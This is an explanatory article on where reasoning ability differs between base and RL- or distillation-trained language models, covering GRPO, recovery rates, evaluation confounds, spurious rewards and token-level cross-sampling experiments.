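# Locating where reasoning ability differs between base and reasoning-trained language models

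## What is being compared, and what would it mean to locate the difference?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A reasoning-trained model is a base model given further training that improves its multi-step problem solving. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such training raised accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, from 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3-Base to 77.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

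Researchers have looked for such a difference in a few word choices, in the model's internal states, in particular layers, and in a small part of its parameters. The experiments require access to both models' internals, so they use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Most of these models have between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and most of the test questions are mathematics problems, so the findings may not hold for much larger models or other subjects.

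### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until an end marker appears or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. A different token early in the response therefore changes the text that all later token probabilities are conditioned on.

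There are two common ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always leads to the same response. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has adjusted them. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. If a model gives "so" a probability of 60%, "wait" 30% and everything else 10%, greedy decoding always picks "so", while sampling at temperature 1 picks "wait" about 30% of the time. The choice of method affects measured scores. Guo and colleagues found that greedy decoding made long responses more repetitive, and they sampled at temperature 0.6 instead.

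Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token position carries a vector (a list of numbers) that at first represents little more than the token itself. Every layer contains two components that read this vector and add something to it. Attention brings in information from earlier positions: it computes how relevant each of them is and adds a weighted mixture of what they hold. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that processes each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does the following to the vector h at one position:

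h ← h + Attention(h, vectors at earlier positions)

h ← h + MLP(h)

The running vector h is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into one score per vocabulary token, then turns those scores into probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers at each position, according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), a study of detectors for machine-written Chinese text.

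Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text, and they differ from token to token. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the attention and MLP components. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use.

### How a base model becomes a reasoning-trained model

One route is reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, which works wherever a program can check the final answer. A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero it ran as follows:

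1. The current model generates a group of sampled responses to one question. DeepSeek used 16 responses per question and 32 questions per training step.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward r, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to a prescribed format.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each response, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
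4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and some versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.
5. The cycle starts again with the updated model. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps.

This procedure doesn't identify which part of a response was good. In the GRPO objective, as set out in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026), all tokens of a response share one advantage, so a filler word gets the same credit as the decisive step. To find out which changes produced the gain, researchers have to experiment on the trained model. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes no reward signal. Each step can therefore only reinforce responses that the current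 model already produces occasionally. This limit matters for the debate about new abilities, although after thousands of steps the current model may be far from the base model.

Researchers call RL that starts directly from the base model "zero-RL", which is why several model names include "Zero". *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) uses the term for training without any supervised fine-tuning beforehand. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to Qwen2.5 base models, with 64 responses per question and a reward that depended only on the answer. It used the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead of GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from each point in the response, and computes advantages from those predictions, so the advantage can vary from token to token.

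Another route is distillation. A stronger model writes solutions, and supervised fine-tuning adjusts the smaller model's weights to make each next token of those solutions more probable. This is again next-token prediction, but on selected text. For the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, Guo and colleagues used about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems, for two or three passes. An RL-trained model learns from its own responses, whereas a distilled model learns from another model's, which may contain steps that the distilled model's own base would almost never generate.

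Some models were trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RL. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) describes QwQ-32B, a model from the Qwen team, as trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning demonstrations and then RL. DeepSeek-R1, the successor of R1-Zero, alternated between stages of the two. Olmo 3 Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained first with supervised fine-tuning, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and then with RL (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

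The term "base model" describes how a model was trained, and the training text may already contain a great deal of worked reasoning. Olmo 3's developers deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the 100 billion tokens used for "midtraining", the middle stage of its training. DeepSeek trained its base model only on web pages and e-books, but Guo and colleagues note that some of those pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. A base model that produces a reasoning behaviour may therefore have learned it from such text.

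### The pairs of models

The same few pairs recur across the experiments.

| Base model | Reasoning-trained model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 32B) | Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), same sizes | RL (PPO) |
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B, 7B), Qwen2.5 (14B, 32B), Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill, same sizes | Distillation |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL |
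| Qwen3 (4B, 8B, 14B) | Versions trained by research groups | RL (GRPO) |
| Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero | RL |

The B in model sizes such as 4B stands for billions of parameters. Llama is a model family from the American company Meta. Some groups trained their own versions of Qwen3. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with the 4B and 8B models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, and Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did it with the 14B model in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*.

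Qwen2.5-32B is especially useful because it is the base of three reasoning-trained models with different training histories, so comparing them holds the starting point fixed. The 1.5B models are less well matched. ORZ-1.5B comes from the general Qwen2.5 model, while the distilled model comes from Qwen2.5-Math, which had already been trained further on mathematical text. A difference between these two pairs of base and reasoning-trained models may reflect the base models as much as the training method. Olmo 3 is also useful because its developers published the training data along with the weights, so researchers can trace a behaviour back to the documents it may have come from.

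### Three places to look

A researcher can look for the difference in the text, in the computation or in the parameters.

To compare the text the models produce, an experimenter gives both models the same preceding tokens and checks which next token each ranks first. A disagreement position is one where these top choices differ. The experimenter can then insert the reasoning-trained model's token at such positions, let the base model generate all the other tokens, and see whether accuracy improves.

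Researchers who study the computation look at activations and layers. They run both models on the same text and compare their residual streams, copy activations from one model into the other, or add a steering vector, a direction in activation space that makes some behaviour more likely. To study the parameters, researchers subtract the base model's weights from the trained model's to see which have changed, and may transplant part of the change into the base model.

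These approaches can give different answers without contradicting each other. For fixed weights, the preceding text determines all the activations, and the final activations determine the probabilities of the next token. Suppose training changes the weights of layer 10. That layer now adds something different to the residual stream, the layers above it process the altered stream, and "wait" overtakes "so" as the most probable next token. Three studies could correctly report the difference as a change in layer 10, a new direction in the residual stream, and a different word. In a real case, Wang and colleagues raised the base model's accuracy by a similar amount whether they let it continue from an opening generated by the RL-trained model or edited its weights to make a favourable opening more probable.

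The claims "the difference is in a few tokens" and "the difference is in the middle layers" can therefore both be true. A small difference in one place also doesn't imply a small difference in another. Changing one layer could alter many tokens, and slight changes spread over all the weights could alter only a few.

### Putting something in and taking it out

There are two basic kinds of experiment. In one, the researcher transfers something, such as tokens, activations or weights, from a donor model to the base model. If accuracy rises to the trained model's level, the transferred part was sufficient for the gain, given what the base model already supplied. In the other, called ablation, the researcher removes or disables a part of the trained model. If the gain disappears, that part was necessary.

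Neither result implies the other. If a model contains two components that do the same job, transferring either could be sufficient even though removing either one does no harm. Disabling almost any early layer will ruin a model's mathematical ability, but it would ruin the base model's too, so the damage does not show that the layer holds what training added. An ablation therefore needs a comparison, such as removing the same part from the base model or removing a random part of equal size. It also matters which model the researcher ablates. Venhoff and colleagues replaced components of their hybrid system with random substitutes and saw its gains shrink or vanish. This shows that the hybrid needs those components, but not that the reasoning-trained model does.

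Experiments that put something in produce a hybrid generation, a response to which both models have contributed. The usual measure of success is the recovery rate, the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

R = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (trained accuracy − base accuracy)

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids by steering base models' activations. In one case, the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 71.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, while its RL-trained counterpart ORZ-7B solved 93.4% and the hybrid solved 90.7%. The hybrid closed 19.2 points of the 21.9-point gap, so R is about 88%. R is 0% if the hybrid does no better than the base model and 100% if it matches the trained one. It is negative if the intervention lowers the base model's score and above 100% if the hybrid outscores the trained model.

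The rate R is more sensitive to small errors when the gap between the base and trained models is small. A one-point change in the hybrid's accuracy moves R by about 4.6 points in the GSM8K case, but by almost 11 points on the AIME problems of Zhang and colleagues, where RL raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%. Differences in decoding can also affect R. In the GSM8K case, the base model and the hybrid used greedy decoding while the trained model sampled at temperature 0.6, so the base and trained models differed in decoding as well as training.

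Zhang and colleagues warn that recovery rates from different interventions cannot be added together, because the interventions may overlap. If two interventions each fix the same half of the problems that the base model failed, R is 50% for each one and also 50% for the two combined.

All these accuracies are values of pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, averaged over the problems. In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts, while a trained model solves one in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other. The base model's pass@1 is 10% and the trained model's is 45%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, so its pass@64 is nearly 100%, while the trained model's is still 50%. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in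 which base models caught up with their RL-trained counterparts at large k.

### Elicitation or new ability

There are two rival accounts of what reasoning training does. The elicitation account holds that the base model can already carry out the necessary steps, and that training makes it do so reliably. Its supporters point out that prompts and other light interventions raise a base model's score without any training, and Wang and colleagues argue that seeing a behaviour after training does not show that it was absent before. The other account holds that training produces abilities the base model did not have. Its supporters can point to the size of the gains and to behaviours that appear late in training. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, reflection with the word "wait" was nearly absent early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues support both accounts,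 describing novel reasoning capabilities that emerge from RL but also crediting the pre-trained model with substantial potential that RL unlocks. The answer may also depend on the training method, because distillation, unlike RL, supplies solutions from outside the model.

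## How much of the score gap is reasoning at all?

A recovery rate counts the whole score gap between the base and trained models as an effect of reasoning training. But a base model can also lose points because the prompt does not suit it, the grader cannot find its answer, or its response hits a length limit. A trained model can gain points by recalling test problems from its pretraining text. An intervention that only fixes the base model's answer format can therefore show a high recovery rate without transferring any reasoning.

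### The prompt

A base model continues text, so it does not always answer a question given on its own. Researchers often wrap the question in a template, a fixed text that sets up a conversation or gives instructions. In few-shot prompting, they put a few solved examples before the question instead. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared these options on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using the same weights and greedy decoding throughout.

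| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 template | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Four solved examples | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Question alone | 61.8% | 69.0% |

The DeepSeek-R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. The 7B Qwen model solved none of the problems with this template, but more than two thirds of them when given only the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the plain question the most familiar format. The Llama and DeepSeek base models, however, answered more often with a template than without one.

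The same researchers trained the 1.5B model with RL under each of the three prompts that contained no solved examples. Given a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached an average of about 40% over five benchmarks. Before training, the averages were 7.9% with the DeepSeek-R1 template and 33.1% with the question alone. RL therefore appears to add about 32 points with the template and about 7 with the question alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that the unsuitable template destroys an ability that RL then rebuilds. A prompt can do this because every later token depends on the prompt, as well as on the opening words of the response.

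### Answer format and stopping

Automatic graders usually look for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a LaTeX box. A base model may reach the right answer but write it somewhere else. It may also continue past its answer with a new question and answer, which the grader then reads by mistake. Some graders have fallbacks for such cases. According to *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), if the extracted answer to a multiple-choice question is not a letter from A to E, Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code reads a letter from the surrounding text.

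*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a base score that is hard to explain by weak reasoning. Before RL, Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.48% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K but 53.6% on the much harder MATH-500. After RL on a different set of problems, it scored 82.18% on GSM8K. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 79.1% for the same base model when the prompt includes four solved examples. Measured from that score, the gain is about 3 points instead of 63. A model that solves half of MATH-500 can do grade-school arithmetic, but these scores aren't enough to tell whether the prompt, the format or a failure to stop generating caused the low GSM8K score.

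Another way to study format is to reward only format. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for any response that contained a non-empty box, whatever was in it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points with a reward for correct answers. The 13.8 points may include more than the effect of format, because training may have changed other habits too. Comparing strict and lenient grading separates format from correctness more directly. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* and found that a short period of RL raised strictly graded accuracy much more than leniently graded accuracy.

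### The limit on response length

Evaluations cut off a response after a fixed number of tokens, and a response without a final answer normally counts as wrong. Liu and colleagues allowed 3,000 tokens, and Venhoff and colleagues allowed 2,048. A tight limit makes the gap too small if it cuts off long solutions from the trained model, and too large if it cuts off rambling responses from the base model. The gap also grows if researchers give the trained model a larger token budget than the base model. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists mismatched budgets as one of three common faults in reported RL gains, and its evidence includes reruns with equal budgets.

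The training algorithm can make responses longer even when the model isn't reasoning more. GRPO divides a response's advantage equally among its tokens. In a wrong response with an advantage of −0.6, each token receives −0.0012 if the response has 500 tokens and −0.0003 if it has 2,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and retrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. Wrong responses became much shorter and accuracy did not fall. They found the same division by length in the PPO code used for the ORZ models. A length limit may therefore lower these models' scores less than their long responses suggest, since some of the responses it cuts off would have been wrong anyway.

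### Problems seen in pretraining

MATH-500 is older than the Qwen2.5 models, and its problems are widely available online. To test whether a model saw the problems in training, researchers give it the first 60% of a problem's text and check whether it can write the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.60% of the MATH-500 problems this way and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.80%, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards. Llama's low score makes it unlikely that the missing text was easy to guess.

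According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, Qwen's developers removed a training text if it shared a sequence of at least 13 tokens with a test item and that sequence covered at least 60% of the shorter of the two. A reworded copy of a problem could pass this filter.

Contamination can make the gap too small or too large. If the base model already recalls the answers when tested, its score is too high and the gap is too small. If it has memorised the answers but rarely produces them until training makes the recall reliable, the gap is too large. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that this happens in Qwen models trained with meaningless rewards. For its tests inside the model, it treats questions the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards as leaked. This assumes part of the conclusion, because a question the model has newly learned to work out would also fit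 that description.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

The format reward was one of five that Shao and colleagues tried. If RL raises scores by teaching a model to reason correctly, a reward that carries no information about correctness should not help. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with all of them:

| Reward | What earns it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
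| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any non-empty box | 13.8 |

The results depended heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which helped less reliably. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong-answer rewards. The results also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models' training data, the substitute rewards changed the 7B model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better.

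Shao and colleagues measured the untrained 7B model at 49.4% using Qwen's default prompt, so training with random rewards brought it to about 70.8%. Liu and colleagues obtained 69.0% from the same model without any training, by leaving out the template. Their evaluation differed in other ways, but the two scores suggest that a better prompt could have produced most of the random-reward gain. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group reported that a "spurious prompt" alone improved the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Correct rewards brought the model to about 78.5%, so they may have added something a prompt did not.

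Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math models' habit of writing Python code as part of their reasoning, even though nothing runs it. Before training, about 65% of the 7B model's responses contained code. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random and other uninformative rewards raised the share containing code above 90%. If the accuracy of each kind of response stayed the same, a model that always used code would score 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The random reward produced a gain of 21.4 points, so about half of it must have another source.

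The proposed explanation for why random rewards change a model is GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token at 90% can't reach its upper limit of 108%, so the rule never stops it from rising, but a token at 1% can't rise above 1.2%. The lower limit applies to both, so over many random updates, tokens that were already likely gain an edge. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced this bias in a minimal setting with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards the action the starting model already preferred, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, behaved as expected.

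Other researchers dispute parts of this account. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task, although the model almost never wrote code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rewards can help even without contamination. Results also vary between runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied RL to checkpoints saved during pretraining. Correct rewards raised the score in both runs at each of 11 checkpoints, while random rewards raised it in 28 of 88 runs at the same checkpoints and lowered it in 59. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' abstract states that the random-reward gains on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

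### Recomputing a recovery rate

RL papers often report low base scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base scores in seven well-known RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. They found large shortfalls in the papers' scores, and in several cases the properly evaluated base model outscored the RL-trained one. They concede that the comparison is not fully fair, because some of the official scores were obtained with solved examples in the prompt and the papers' scores were not. But they argue that a model said to reason better after RL should at least outscore the base model given a few such examples, since adding them requires no training.

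The hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues show what a different base score does to a recovery rate. In their GSM8K test, Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, the steered hybrid 95.5% and the RL-trained ORZ-32B 97.2%, for a recovery rate of about 94%. The base score is odd, because the 7B and 14B models did better, at 71.5% and 77.3%. With four solved examples, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives 92.9% for the 32B model, and its scores rise steadily with size from the 0.5B model to the 32B model. Using 92.9% as the baseline, the recovery rate becomes

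R = (95.5 − 92.9) / (97.2 − 92.9) = 2.6 / 4.3 ≈ 60%

The gap shrinks from 27.7 points to 4.3. By the original measure, an intervention that only brought the base model up to its few-shot score would have had a recovery rate of 84%. The same substitution for the other RL-trained pairs gives:

| Pair | Base score, bare prompt | Base score, four examples | Recovery rate, bare prompt | Recovery rate, four examples |
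|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.0% | 41.6% | 83% | 30% |
| 1.5B | 51.9% | 68.5% | 71% | −6% |
| 7B | 71.5% | 85.4% | 88% | 66% |
| 32B | 69.5% | 92.9% | 94% | 60% |

This is an illustration, not a correction, because Qwen's developers used a different prompt and grader, and the hybrids never saw the solved examples, which might have raised their scores too. The new rates are also fragile because the gap is only 4.3 points, so a one-point change in the hybrid's accuracy moves R by 23 points.

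Venhoff and colleagues gave the base models and hybrids only a question and the letter "A:", so that any reasoning behaviour would come from the steering and not the prompt. But the trained models received a chat template and an instruction to reason step by step, so the gap also includes the effect of those. The problem may be confined to GSM8K. The 32B base model scored 61.1% on MATH-500 with the bare prompt, while Qwen's developers report 57.7% on the larger MATH benchmark with four examples, so a few-shot baseline would probably not lower the recovery rate on MATH-500.

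### What a fair baseline needs

Researchers should give the base model, the hybrid and the trained model the same prompt, decoding method and length limit. They should also repeat the comparison with several prompts, because a shared prompt can suit only one of the models, as the DeepSeek-R1 template shows.

One of these prompts should contain a few solved examples, which show a base model how to answer and where to stop without changing its weights. Few-shot prompting does not always give a base model's best score, since Qwen2.5-Math scored higher with the question alone. If the hybrid only matches the few-shot score, the intervention may have supplied no more than the examples would.

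Evaluations should score every response with both a strict grader, which requires the prescribed format, and a lenient one, which accepts a correct answer in any form. If the gap between the models is large under the strict grader and small under the lenient one, most of the strict-grader gap comes from formatting. Reporting how many responses reached the length limit would reveal failures to stop.

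Finally, the comparison needs test problems written or generated after the models' training data was collected. AIME 2025 meets this condition for Qwen2.5, but it has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Newly generated problems can provide a larger set, but only for models trained before their publication.

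## At which tokens do the models differ, and does swapping those tokens transfer the gain?

Given the same preceding text, a base model and the RL-trained model made from it usually favour the same next token. Researchers have measured how often they differ and have generated responses in which the base model chooses most of the tokens and the trained model chooses the rest. In one such experiment, changing about 4% of the tokens closed almost the whole accuracy gap between the two models. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers chose which tokens to change and which model supplied the replacements.

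### Measuring the difference at each position

The experimenter runs both models over a finished response and compares their next-token probabilities at every position. The text stays fixed, so neither model's predictions affect the later tokens.

Simply counting disagreement positions ignores how strongly each model prefers its top choice. A divergence compares the full sets of probabilities instead. If P stands for the base model's probabilities and Q for the trained model's, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence takes their average, M = (P + Q) / 2, and measures how far each lies from it:

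JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Here KL(P ‖ M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P(v) × ln(P(v) / M(v)) over all tokens v. Suppose there are only three candidates:

| Next token | Base model (P) | Trained model (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "then" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "wait" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

KL(P ‖ M) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.133

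KL(Q ‖ M) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.117

The JS divergence is half the sum of the two, about 0.125. It is 0 when the two models agree exactly and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no candidate tokens in common. KL alone becomes infinite if a token has zero probability under one model but not the other, which happens easily when researchers discard unlikely tokens before comparing.

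The size of the divergence doesn't reliably show whether the models' top choices differ. If the base model gives "so" 99% and "wait" 1%, and the trained model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.14, although both models prefer "so". If one model gives "so" 51% and "wait" 49%, and the other gives them 49% and 51%, the top choices differ but the divergence is only 0.0002.

The meaning of the divergence also depends on which model wrote the response. If the trained model wrote it, the divergence measures how the base model would have to change to reproduce it. If the base model wrote it, the divergence shows where the trained model would have written something different, including in passages of repetition or confusion that the trained model might never have produced.

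### How many positions change

Before reasoning models became common, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, made a similar comparison for chat assistants. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token in the answers. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the opening words of refusals. The models differed less later in a response, because seeing the assistant's opening made the base model predict more like the assistant. Lin and colleagues concluded that chat training mostly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

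Reasoning training raises accuracy on hard problems, so style is a less obvious explanation for its effect. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of it. One, from the SimpleRL project, used GRPO. The other used DAPO, an extension of GRPO that drops the penalty for drifting from a reference model. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every AIME 2024 problem. The JS divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

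These percentages partly reflect how Meng and colleagues sampled. They used top-p sampling with a value of 0.7, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities total 70% and discards the rest. If both models give the same token at least 70%, only that token remains and the divergence is exactly zero, even if one model gives it 72% and the other 99%. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with estimates of the full probabilities, and the vast majority of positions still showed almost no divergence. They found the same pattern on AIME 2025, on graduate-level science questions, and in RL-trained versions of Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

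Even a small percentage of changes can be many tokens in a long response, since 17% of 3,000 tokens is about 500. Agreement at most positions is also unsurprising in mathematical text, because much of each line follows from what precedes it. Any two competent models would predict the same second half of a long word or the same closing bracket of an expression.

For comparison, Meng and colleagues also trained the same base model by supervised fine-tuning on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This model diverged from the base at many more positions, and throughout the response. The tokens it preferred were also more often ones to which the base model assigned low probability. Further training therefore does not always change only a few tokens. However, the two models were trained on different data as well as by different methods, and the fine-tuned model may have picked up DeepSeek-R1's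 phrasing.

### What the changed positions have in common

In both RL-trained models, the average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to choosing an approach and the late rise to formatting the answer and ending the response. The late changes could therefore raise a score without improving the reasoning. Individual responses varied widely around these averages and had isolated high-divergence positions throughout.

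The base model also tends to be uncertain at the changed positions. Entropy, the usual measure of this uncertainty, is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all candidate tokens, where p is a token's probability. It is 0 if the model is certain and about 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. In the three-token example, the base model's entropy is 0.90. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy over more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in answer to AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose", which often begin a new step or change direction. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas.

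The same researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DAPO and compared the 20% of token positions with the highest entropy before and after training. About 87% of these positions were the same, compared with 20% expected by chance, so RL left the model uncertain in mostly the same places.

Training can change predictions even at positions where the base model had low entropy. Meng and colleagues examined the positions with a JS divergence above 0.1. SimpleRL had mostly changed positions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO had also changed many where it was confident. To check whether the clipping limit was responsible, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO at both limits. Training with the higher limit changed more positions, and a larger share of them had low entropy in the base model.

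A token's identity is a poor predictor of whether the two models differ at that position. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions under DAPO, but the models barely differed at most of its occurrences.

At high-divergence positions, the trained model's most likely token was usually one that the base model already ranked highly. It was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. In around 30% of cases it was also the base model's most likely token, so training had changed its probability but not its rank. About 5% of the DAPO model's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, compared with almost none for SimpleRL.

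Meng and colleagues conclude that RL mostly selects among tokens that were already plausible under the base model, though they add that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter. This conclusion holds for single tokens but not necessarily for whole solutions, because the base model may almost never produce a particular response even if every token in it is plausible. For example, if a solution depends on 38 tokens to which the base model gives 20% each, the base model would sample all of them less than once in 10^26 attempts. This doesn't show that the base model can't solve the problem, since there may be many other ways to write a correct solution.

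### Swapping tokens between the models

To find out whether the changed tokens cause the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call cross-sampling. In the forward direction, the base model writes the response and the RL-trained model is the donor:

1. Both models receive the question and the text generated so far.
2. A program computes the JS divergence between their next-token probabilities.
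3. If the divergence is above a threshold, the program samples the next token from the RL-trained model. Otherwise it samples from the base model.
4. The program adds the token to the text and repeats these steps until the response ends or reaches a limit of 8,000 tokens.

For Qwen2.5-32B, the thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1, depending on the trained model, the test and the direction. The researchers also capped the number of interventions, after which the base model completed the response alone. Repeating the experiment with increasing caps shows how accuracy depends on the number of tokens taken from the donor.

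In the reverse experiment, the RL-trained model writes the response except at high-divergence positions, where the base model supplies the tokens. This tests whether the gain survives without the trained model's tokens at those positions, while the forward experiment tests whether those tokens are sufficient for the gain.

Sampling from the other model often gives the same token. On AIME 2024, the SimpleRL donor intervened about 75 times per response but changed only 38 tokens. The table counts only changed tokens, at the point where accuracy had roughly reached the other model's level:

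| Test and trained model | Direction | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
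| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, the recovery rates are at least 97% for SimpleRL and 98% for DAPO. On AIME 2025, both hybrids slightly outscored the trained models. Meng and colleagues suggest that a hybrid may sometimes avoid the trained model's mistakes. A lead of one or two points could also be noise, since each test has only 30 problems and the table reports a selected point on each curve.

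The design itself guarantees part of this result. With a threshold of zero and no cap, the trained model would choose the token wherever the two models differ at all, so the hybrid would behave exactly like the trained model. Meng and colleagues derive a limit on the remaining difference for a version of the procedure that uses KL as its switching rule:

KL(hybrid ‖ trained model) ≤ threshold × expected number of tokens left to the base model

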